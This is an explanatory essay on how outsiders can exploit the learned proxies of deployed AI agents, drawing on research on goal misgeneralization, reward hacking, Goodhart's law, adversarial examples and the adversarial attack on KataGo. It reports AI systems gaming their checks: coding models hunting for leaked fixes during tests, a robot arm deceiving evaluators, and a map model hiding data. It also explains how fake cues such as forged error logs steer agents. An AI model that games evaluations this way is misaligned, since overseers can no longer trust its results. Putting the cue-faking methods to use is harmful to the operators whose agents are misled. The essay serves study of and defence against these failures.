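# How outsiders exploit the learned proxies of deployed AI agents

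## What is a learned proxy, and why can an outsider exploit it?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations, chooses actions and carries them out over many steps on somebody's behalf. Some agents play games or steer robots. Many newer ones are language models that use tools to restart servers, check invoices, answer customers and buy things online. The person or organisation an agent works for is its *operator*, and the agent succeeds when it does what the operator intends.

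Operators can rarely train an agent on exactly what they care about. A company with a data centre wants healthy machines, but no instrument measures health directly, so the company uses indicators that usually track it, such as error counts, response times and alarms. A measurable stand-in like this is a *proxy*. It can stand in for what the operator wants or for a fact the agent needs to know. A *cue* is something narrower, the particular signal that triggers the agent's response, such as a burst of error messages at three in the morning. Agents learn many such links between cue and response during training without anyone writing them down, and a proxy that an agent has come to rely on in this way is a *learned proxy*.

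The operator does not control everything the agent observes. Customers send it requests, strangers write the web pages it reads, and suppliers fill in the forms it processes. A *third party*, or outsider, is anyone who can affect what the agent observes but has no authority over its task, training or instructions. Suppose an outsider wants a rival's server offline and learns that the rival's maintenance agent takes a server offline whenever errors accumulate. Because the agent responds to errors as it learned to, the outsider may only need to cause them, without breaking into the agent, changing its code or giving it a new instruction.

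### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

People use the word "goal" for several different things, and problems arise when these differ. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an ideal objective, a design objective and a revealed objective, which it also calls wishes, blueprint and behaviour. For the maintenance agent, the wish is that the company's services keep running with as few interruptions as possible. The blueprint is whatever the engineers wrote into training. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, that means a numerical reward, perhaps a point for every simulated fault the agent clears and a penalty for every minute of downtime. The behaviour is what the trained agent does once deployed, and the objective that best describes this behaviour is its *learned objective*.

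What designers specify differs from what they want because writing down preferences is slow and people leave things out. Most familiar stories about AI systems cheating at their tasks begin with this difference. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat the problem as a form of uncertainty. They assume that a designer could specify their own preferences given enough time, but does not know at the outset which specification is right.

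An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its training objective is correct. In a new situation, it may keep all its skills but use them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and its clearest example comes from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. Software generates an endless supply of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few.

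In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this sort. They then tested it on levels where the only change was that the coin stood at a random spot the character could reach. The agent got past the obstacles as well as before, but it generally went past the coin too and carried on to the end of the level.

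The number of coins collected understates the agent's failure, because a character that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved right, sometimes angling up or down, collected it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference plausibly reflects the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level shown in the paper, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong's team was promoting its own remedy, but the comparison does not depend on it.

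In training the coin had always stood next to a wall, so "get to the wall" would explain the agent's behaviour as well as "move right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. But the system's critic, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two proxies in place of the coin, with the agent's behaviour following "move right" and the critic's estimates following the wall.

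An agent can fail in a new setting by breaking down. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of its environment upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That kind of failure might be enough for an outsider who only wants to cause damage, but for most other purposes an agent that remains good at its job and has the wrong target is more useful.

### Why training cannot separate a cue from its target

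In every CoinRun training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent that sought the coin and an agent that simply ran right received the same reward. Training favours one version of an agent over another only on the basis of reward, so it could not favour either of these two.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a complete way of acting) that is best under a proxy goal R̃ is also best under the true goal R. Training on such a level cannot steer an agent away from the proxy, because an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns the full true reward. The CoinRun agent trained only on non-distinguishing levels.

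Including a few training levels where the two goals diverge may not prevent an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the goals diverge in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops once the agent's average is within some margin ε of the best, so the proxy-following agent is good enough if α is no bigger than ε. For example, if the goals diverge in one level in a thousand and training stops within 0.01 of the best average, an agent that always follows the proxy still meets the standard.

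This does not always happen. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved CoinRun results. But in one of their mazes, where the target was a piece of cheese, the agent kept using location as a proxy even when the cheese's position varied within a corner region, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use β for the share of situations in deployment where the proxy and the goal diverge. The loss that an agent following the proxy can cause grows with β. Their model treats β as a property of the environment where the agent is deployed, but an outsider who can produce the cue at will partly controls it. That outsider can quickly break a match between proxy and goal that held through years of normal operation.

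Several goals fit the same training record, and the agent ends up with one of them. Which one depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or is denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it in mazes where keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

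It is hard to predict which feature will count as simpler. One maze agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study of 108 maze agents and 276 pairs of coloured shapes, and found that shape had the stronger influence overall. They also found that a preference for a feature learned in a first round of training persisted after a second round in which that feature no longer mattered. An agent's response to a cue may therefore come from a stage of training that its current operator knows little about.

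Language models show the same effect with text. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models on a version in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward the models received was correct. On a test with the answers shuffled, this training cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from 82% to 31%, not far above guessing. The model chose A 94% of the time. Some larger models lost little accuracy after the same training, but size alone did not predict which ones.

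At least one of the models could still do the mathematics. According to a second model used as a judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its written reasoning but then made the wrong final choice on about two thirds of the questions. A mechanical check of the last number in the reasoning gave a figure nearer a fifth, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A reader who checked only the reasoning would miss these errors.

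### Proxies for facts and proxies for value

Some proxies stand in for facts, as an alarm does for a fault, and others stand in for value, as a five-star rating does for the quality of a product or an answer. An outsider can fake both kinds, but the agent's error occurs at a different point in each case. A false alarm gives a maintenance agent a false belief about the world, and its response may be sensible given that belief. Bought reviews can leave a shopping agent with accurate beliefs about what is for sale but make it rank the products wrongly.

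A factual claim can in principle be checked by inspection, as when an engineer opens a machine to look for a fault. A judgement of quality is harder to check, because it is usually checked against another judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The evaluators' approval was a proxy for correctness. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points to a similar weakness in neural networks that learn to score outcomes. Any other agent that wants a high score from such a network has a reason to look for its errors.

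Many cues combine a factual claim with a verdict. A product review, for example, may include both a claim that the battery lasted two years and a five-star rating. It still matters which of the two an agent relies on, because another instrument may expose a false claim about the battery, but a second reader of the same planted reviews may well reach the same verdict as the first.

### An alarm that is right two times in three

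Take the maintenance agent again, and divide its working life into hours. A fault is present in 1% of hours. The alarm sounds in 95% of the hours with a fault and in 0.5% of the normal ones. These are invented figures for a rather good alarm. The chance that an alarm means a fault comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the alarms that faults cause by all the alarms there are:

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.0095 ÷ 0.01445 ≈ 66%

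So a third of the alarms are false, but it may still be right to act on every one. If a needed intervention helps the operator as much as a needless one hurts, acting is the better choice whenever the chance of a fault is above one half.

Now an outsider finds a way to set the alarm off, and does so until it sounds in 20% of normal hours. Only one number in the formula changes:

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.0095 ÷ 0.2075 ≈ 5%

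Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year, the counts look like this.

| | Before | With faked alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 100 | 100 |
| Alarms in those hours | 95 | 95 |
| Alarms in normal hours | about 50 | 1,980 |
| Share of alarms that mean a fault | 66% | 5% |
| Useful interventions minus needless ones | about +45 | −1,885 |

The machines are as reliable as before, and the alarm still catches 95 faults in 100. A more sensitive alarm would hardly help. Even if it caught every fault, the share of alarms that signal real faults would rise only from 4.6% to 4.8%, because faults are so rare that false alarms from the 9,900 normal hours far outnumber real ones. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* about systems that monitor computer networks for break-ins, where the rate of false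 alarms limits performance. Axelsson was concerned with false alarms that a detector produces unprovoked. An outsider who can cause more of them can change the number that most affects the share.

The trained agent keeps acting on alarms even when they are faked, because a faked alarm looks the same to it as a real one. During training, an alarm usually meant a fault, and acting on it was usually rewarded. A person in the control room would probably grow suspicious after the third false call-out of the night. An agent could too if it tracked how its alarms turned out, but training gave it no reason to, because alarms never became unreliable there.

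In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, another character, controlled by a simple program, was often there and visited the spheres correctly, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a character that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It could observe its own past reward, but it kept following as it lost points at sphere after sphere, and it finished far below an agent that acted at random. Nobody had designed the environment to produce this failure.

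The character in that experiment was close to an outsider because it had no authority over the agent and influenced it only by being watched. But the researchers controlled the character, just as they moved the coins and shuffled the answers. These experiments establish that agents rely on cues and continue to do so after the cues become unreliable. Other evidence is needed to show whether an outsider with limited access can find such a cue and benefit from exploiting it.

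### When faking a cue pays

Every agent relies on imperfect proxies, and most of them come to no harm. An outsider can profit from one only if four conditions hold together:

1. The outsider can reach the cue.
2. Faking the cue is cheaper than causing the real thing.
3. The agent's response is predictable.
4. The response benefits the outsider.

Outsiders can affect some cues much more easily than others. Most people cannot get to a temperature sensor inside a locked cabinet, but anyone can raise a public website's count of failed requests by sending a request that fails. Outsiders can also affect a cue indirectly, for example by influencing customers whose complaints the agent reads.

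The easiest condition to overlook is that the sign must be easier to produce than the thing it stands for. If an outsider could trip the fault alarm only by damaging the server, the alarm would be accurate, and the operator would have a sabotage problem instead of a proxy problem. Likewise, a seller who can win good reviews only by making good products isn't exploiting the proxy. Hendrycks and colleagues, who list adversaries as well as optimisers among those who game proxies, retell the story of a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras, killed them and collected the money. The story, often used to introduce Goodhart's law, may well be a legend, but it meets all four conditions. Anyone could hand in a dead snake, breeding one was presumably easier than hunting one, and the governor had announced that he would pay and how much.

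An outsider can exploit an agent's predictable response without understanding the agent, as long as a given cue produces a given action often enough to be worth the effort. Agents behave more regularly outside their training conditions than one might expect. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents can also pick up habits from very few examples. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, and anyone who wanted to delay its answer by one exchange could have relied on that habit.

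An outsider can gain, for example, a refund, downtime for a rival, a higher place on a list, or an hour in which the agent is busy elsewhere. The gain depends on what the operator has authorised the agent to do. A faked alarm helps the outsider far less if the agent can only write a ticket for a human engineer than if it can shut down a server by itself.

### Measuring reliance on a cue

Phrases like "what the agent pursues" imply that the agent has an aim, which researchers dispute. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that many studies of AI misbehaviour use the language of beliefs and goals when the findings don't support it, and note that one model can play many roles on request. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a dog's drives are fairly easy to guess, while it is an open question which drives, if any, a language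 model has. Shah and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining goal misgeneralization in terms of behaviour. Under their definition, the behaviour only has to be consistent with a goal, and the model need not represent that goal internally or desire it.

A tester can measure a model's reliance on a cue by changing only that cue and recording what happens to the behaviour. Mishra and colleagues did this with a question that offered a harmful option and an honest one. After the always-A training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when it was listed as A, and in none when the same words were listed as B. This was a single question put to the most susceptible model, so the figure is a poor basis for generalising. But the test separates the effect of position from that of content without any theory of the model's goals, and it shows that for this model and this question,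 whoever orders the options largely decides the answer.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how a useless object distracts an agent, though they acknowledge that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents. Their agent, a language model called GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. Other grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key.

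The argument over inner aims does matter for predicting how an agent will respond to cues that nobody has tested. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, describes rival views, including that trained systems will come to seek reward for its own sake and that reward only gives them a collection of context-dependent habits. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that a system driven by a "kludge" of proxies can behave just like one with a single overriding aim in training, then behave differently in deployment. A maintenance agent with a bundle of habits might restart a server at every alarm and respond to nothing else. One that sought a good score from its overseers might respond to any sign that a good score was available, including signs that never appeared in its training, so a list of the cues it had responded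 to so far would be a poor guide to which others it would respond to.

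## How does this differ from specification gaming and from adversarial examples?

Without any help from an outsider, an agent can exploit a flaw in its own objective to score well in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. Outsiders have long attacked models with *adversarial examples*, inputs they alter, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads them. A faked cue resembles specification gaming because a proxy no longer tracks what it stood for, and it resembles an adversarial example because someone outside the operator's control chooses what the model observes.

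### When an agent games its own score

In the best-known case, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, retells the case.

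Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Take a proxy reward and the true one, and write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. The pair is *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy score and lowers the true one:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic and bedroom, the proxy leaves out the kitchen but never scores a worse result above a better one, so it is unhackable. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the latter. Small differences in value can matter too. An equal reward for every room is safe when the rooms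 are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Unhackable proxies become very rare when an agent can make some of its choices at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. In a simple version of the argument, an agent plays the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise. A third policy might score the same as a 60% chance of the best policy on the proxy, but the same as only a 40% chance on the true reward. Switching from a 50% mixture to this third policy would then raise the proxy score and lower the true one.

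Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. By their definition, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because an agent could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to come across that option.

Hackability also depends on the environment, which an outsider can change. Suppose the maintenance agent earns one point for every alarm it answers, and compare two policies, answering every alarm and ignoring them all. Over the same 10,000 hours as before, if nobody fakes an alarm, answering earns about 145 points and helps the operator on balance. Ignoring the alarms scores zero on both the proxy and the true measure, so answering is better on both. Once the outsider fakes alarms, answering earns 2,075 points but does the operator far more harm than good. Answering still scores higher on the proxy, but ignoring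 now scores higher on the true measure. The outsider has made the proxy hackable without changing the reward or the agent. In specification gaming, the agent adopts a new policy in an unchanged environment, whereas here it keeps its old policy after the outsider changes the environment.

Current systems still game their specifications. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 hard repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Developers often train such models on similar tasks and reward them for passing hidden tests. If they prepare a task carelessly, the project history from after the bug report still contains the real fix. Gui removed that later history and cut off the network, but nearly every model still searched for the fix in discarded history, temporary folders and elsewhere on the machine. At least one model did so on every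 task except two of the easier ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might have survived in the copied files.

Gui counts cheating broadly. The most serious category includes listing the software libraries on the machine, which an honest engineer might also do. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui considered cheating, and Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models. Gui infers that the models that cheated learned to search for answers in training environments that did leak them, but Gui did not observe their training. If the inference is right, specification gaming in training can give a model a habit that an outsider can later exploit by placing something that looks like an answer where the model will search.

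### Goodhart's law with one party and with several

Specification gaming and faked cues are both examples of Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure stops being useful once someone targets it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. A related online post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, illustrates three of them using the example of height and basketball.

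In the *regressional* variant, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. A coach who picks players by height will find the tallest less good than their height suggests. If ability and noise are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, a candidate who measures 4 has an expected ability of only 2. This happens with any imperfect measure. In the *extremal* variant, the relationship between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the *causal* variant, somebody changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who notices that good basketball players are tall might take up basketball in order to grow, which would improve their skill but not their height.

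In the fourth variant, *adversarial*, another party with its own aims breaks the link between measure and goal. That party works through the other three mechanisms, so this variant differs from them in who acts. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' marks makes the marks useless as a measure of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as causal if the teacher relies on the marks, and as a different case if somebody else does, though the alteration may be identical.

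"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" divides the adversarial variant by where the other party's motive comes from. In a cobra effect, the party that relies on the measure creates the motive by rewarding results. In *adversarial misalignment*, the other party already wants something and uses its knowledge of which measure will guide the decision to get it. An outsider who fakes alarms to get a rival's server taken offline is an example of adversarial misalignment, because the operator never offered a reward for alarms.

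A small model shows how this works. Manheim and Garrabrant call the party that relies on the measure the regulator (R) and the other party the agent (A), which in the case of a deployed AI system means the operator's side and the outsider respectively:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The regulator's measure M_R is its goal G_R plus an irrelevant quantity X. The outsider wants G_A and knows how the regulator measures, so it favours situations in which G_A × X is high. Suppose the regulator is a shopping agent that picks products by their ratings, and the outsider is a seller. X is the part of a rating unrelated to quality, and G_A is the seller's profit on the product, both measured relative to their averages. G_A × X is high when both are above average or both are below, so the seller arranges undeserved praise for its more profitable products and undeserved complaints about the others.

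Across the whole catalogue, this effort gains the seller nothing by itself, because a high M_A goes with a high profit where X is positive and a low profit where X is negative, and the two cancel out. But the shopping agent then picks highly rated products, which mostly have a positive X, and among those a high M_A goes with a high profit. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the outsider's choice of measure as "purely parasitic", since it is worth something only because of what the victim will do next. Similarly, filling a log with faked errors is pointless unless somebody acts on the log.

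Manheim's paper extends the analysis to five kinds of failure among several parties, some of which can occur without ill will. In *accidental steering*, the parties' combined actions push a system to an outcome none of them anticipated, as when two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. *Coordination failure* occurs when parties with compatible aims get in each other's way, as when scientists put effort into grant applications that they could have put into research. In *adversarial optimisation*, an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's understanding, as when a trader's purchases lure others into buying. *Input spoofing and filtering* means supplying false evidence or hiding true evidence. Examples include fake reviews, and orders that a trader posts and quickly cancels. In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls the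 system the victim runs on and can change the victim's reward directly.

Faked cues can fall into more than one of these categories. A forged log entry is input spoofing, but a burst of failed requests that an outsider really sends is closer to the trader's real purchases, because the logged errors did occur and only their apparent meaning is misleading. Manheim's formal model of spoofing also assumes that the victim is still learning, so false evidence corrupts what it learns. A deployed agent with fixed responses can fall for a faked cue without learning from it.

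### Small changes to an input

An attacker who makes an adversarial example starts with an input x, such as a photograph of a cat, and a wrong answer t, such as "dog". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the search for the altered photograph as

x_adv = arg min L(x′, t), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the model's loss, a number that falls as the model grows more confident that x′ shows a dog. The attacker wants the altered image with the lowest loss within a distance ε of the original. Under one common way of measuring distance, ε limits the change to each pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift each brightness value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The limit is there so that a person still sees a cat in the altered photograph and the correct answer stays the same.

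Ilyas and colleagues argue that models make such errors because they rely on patterns that really do predict the answer, whereas earlier work had tended to treat the errors as aberrations that arise because images have so many dimensions or because training data contain chance patterns. In the paper's simplest setting, a label y is either +1 or −1, and a feature f assigns a number f(x) to every image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Many features are useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not distinguish them from robust ones because it rewards only accuracy.

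The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used photographs with apparently wrong labels. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an existing model misclassified it, then labeled the image with the class that model had chosen. A cat with invisible changes might be labeled "dog", for example. They trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the new model got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned from the invisible changes, so those labeled "dog" must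 have carried patterns that real photographs of dogs share.

If so, an adversarial example and a faked cue work in much the same way. The model relies on a pattern that coincided with the right answer in training, as running right coincided with reaching the coin in CoinRun, and an outsider produces the pattern without what it used to accompany. Much of the remaining difference is in what people can do about it. When the cue is an error count, an engineer can name it, knows why it should indicate a fault and can ask who caused the errors. Nobody looking at the cat can see the fragile pattern, let alone ask where it came from. Faked cues also have no counterpart to the limit ε, since an outsider may fake ten thousand errors as long as they pass for errors.

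Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of each model they attacked, each from different random starting values, and checked whether the attacks also changed the copies' answers. An altered image should affect the copies too if it carries a real pattern from the data, but not if it exploits a quirk of one model. When only very small changes were allowed, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited such quirks, which the paper calls *adversarial bugs*. With larger changes, most successful attacks used real patterns.

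The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made images that fooled one model but not its copies, then randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured them. The model returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, while ordinary adversarial examples still got the same wrong answer about 95% of the time after the same changes. Faked cues have no equivalent of an adversarial bug, because the bug is not a proxy for anything.

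Another paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questions whether the fragile patterns count as useful features. However, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment that trained models on apparently mislabelled images and got similar results for accuracy. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues had tried to filter the fragile patterns out of the training images, and found that ordinary training on the filtered images produced a model with good resistance to attack. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment, the model classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly on adversarial examples. They conclude that the filtered images still contained fragile patterns.

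### Beating a Go program with legal moves

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced a different kind of attacker, who controls another player in the victim's environment and can influence the victim only through that player's actions, not by editing what the victim observes. They trained such players, known as *adversarial policies*, against agents in simulated robotics environments. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that those victims were less capable than people and that an attacker could often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. Wang's team chose a harder target, KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

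KataGo has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that explores how the game might continue. The attackers could show the network any position and read its output, but could not see its weights. They trained a randomly initialised network on games against fixed copies of KataGo. A Go program normally searches ahead as if its opponent would play the way it does, but the attacking program used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the attackers started with early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as their program improved.

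The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the version with the new rule. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often discovers the danger just one move before the capture. The attacker examined 600 positions per move, and KataGo's search varied:

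| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the new rule and the last two for KataGo without it. The rule made little difference. Without it, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The team estimates that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps KataGo, but not nearly enough to make it safe, and searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

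Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker learned only how to beat KataGo and is otherwise a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, while still predicting their moves as if they were KataGo.

People transferred the strategy to other Go programs much better than the attacking program did. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat Leela Zero. The expert beat the KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, and KataGo's developers have partly trained the weakness away.

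The Go attack is an intermediate case between an adversarial example and a faked cue. The attacker may change the position as much as the rules allow, so nothing corresponds to ε, and KataGo receives the exact board position. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning is a learned proxy for the real state of the game, and the attacker steers play towards positions where that estimate is badly wrong. Unlike a faked cue, though, the attack gives KataGo no false information.

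### Five criteria and five cases

The three phenomena are easy to tell apart in simple cases. In specification gaming, the agent or its training does the optimising, and the agent's behaviour changes so that its score rises, whether or not an outsider benefits. In an adversarial example, an outsider optimises a small change to an input and benefits when the agent gives an answer that no competent person would give. An outsider who fakes a cue also chooses the change and benefits from it, but alters something that the agent treats as evidence. The agent's response would be right if the evidence were genuine, and a competent person might well respond the same way.

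Mixed cases are harder. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car takes it for a speed-limit sign. Someone else projects the image of a pedestrian onto the road, and the car brakes. A third person fills a server's log with false errors. A fourth leaves a file that looks like a finished solution where a coding agent is likely to search, and the agent copies it along with whatever else the file contains. With the Go attack, that makes five cases:

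| Case | Who optimises? | What changes? | Who gains? | Right if the cue were true? | Would a competent person be fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop sign | Outsider | Surface of a real sign | Outsider | Depends on what counts as the cue | No |
| Projected pedestrian | Outsider, with little effort | Light on the road | Outsider | Yes | Perhaps, for a moment |
| Go attack | Outsider's program | Position on the board | Outsider | No, the position is real and the reply is bad | No |
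| Fake error log | Outsider | Record of errors | Outsider | Yes | Quite likely, at first |
| Planted shortcut | Outsider and agent | Files within the agent's reach | Outsider, and perhaps the agent's score | Depends on the operator | Depends on the disguise |

An outsider gains in all five cases. This distinguishes them from ordinary specification gaming, but not from one another.

With the planted shortcut, both the agent and the outsider optimise. The agent searches for an easy way to a high score, and the outsider has guessed where it will search. Terminology can add to the confusion, since researchers have called faked error logs "adversarial reward-hacking" even though the outsider does the optimising there.

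Something very like an adversarial example can also arise without an outsider. In one case that Dharna and colleagues collected, an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. It found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting, because the network mispredicted what they would do. In another, a system that turned aerial photographs into maps and back hid a nearly invisible copy of each photograph in the map, so it could restore details that the map did not appear to contain.

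What was changed is also a weak guide for telling these categories apart. Stickers on a sign can be an adversarial example even though anyone can see them, so a limit ε on the size of the change doesn't reliably define the category. A misleading error message may be forged text or the record of a request that really failed, and the agent may respond identically to both.

A competent person's reaction depends on time and equipment. A driver at speed might brake for the projected pedestrian, but someone standing beside the road would not. People can also fall for specification gaming, as when the agent itself fakes a cue. Dharna and colleagues retell how a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its claw between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluators thought it had succeeded.

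The most useful criterion is whether the response would be right if the cue were true, but applying it requires agreement on what the cue is. A car that drives past a stickered stop sign is responding correctly to false evidence if the cue is "a speed-limit sign", but misreading true evidence if the cue is "a stop sign with stickers on it". The work of Ilyas and colleagues makes this harder to settle, because the stickers may reproduce a pattern that was associated with speed-limit signs in training. For the planted shortcut, whether the response would be right depends on what the operator wants. Copying even a genuine fix would be cheating in Gui's tests, but a company that wants its software repaired might welcome a genuine fix from any source.

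When the criterion gives a clear answer, it shows where the weakness lies. Braking for a pedestrian and investigating a burst of errors are sound responses, so perceiving the errors more sharply or understanding servers better would not protect the agent. It would need to find out where the errors came from. KataGo, by contrast, misjudges the position. It has perfect information about the board, and checking who placed the stones would not help. The coding agent that copies a planted file has both weaknesses, because it habitually looks for ready-made answers and cannot tell who left this one.

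## When does a faked cue count as prompt injection?

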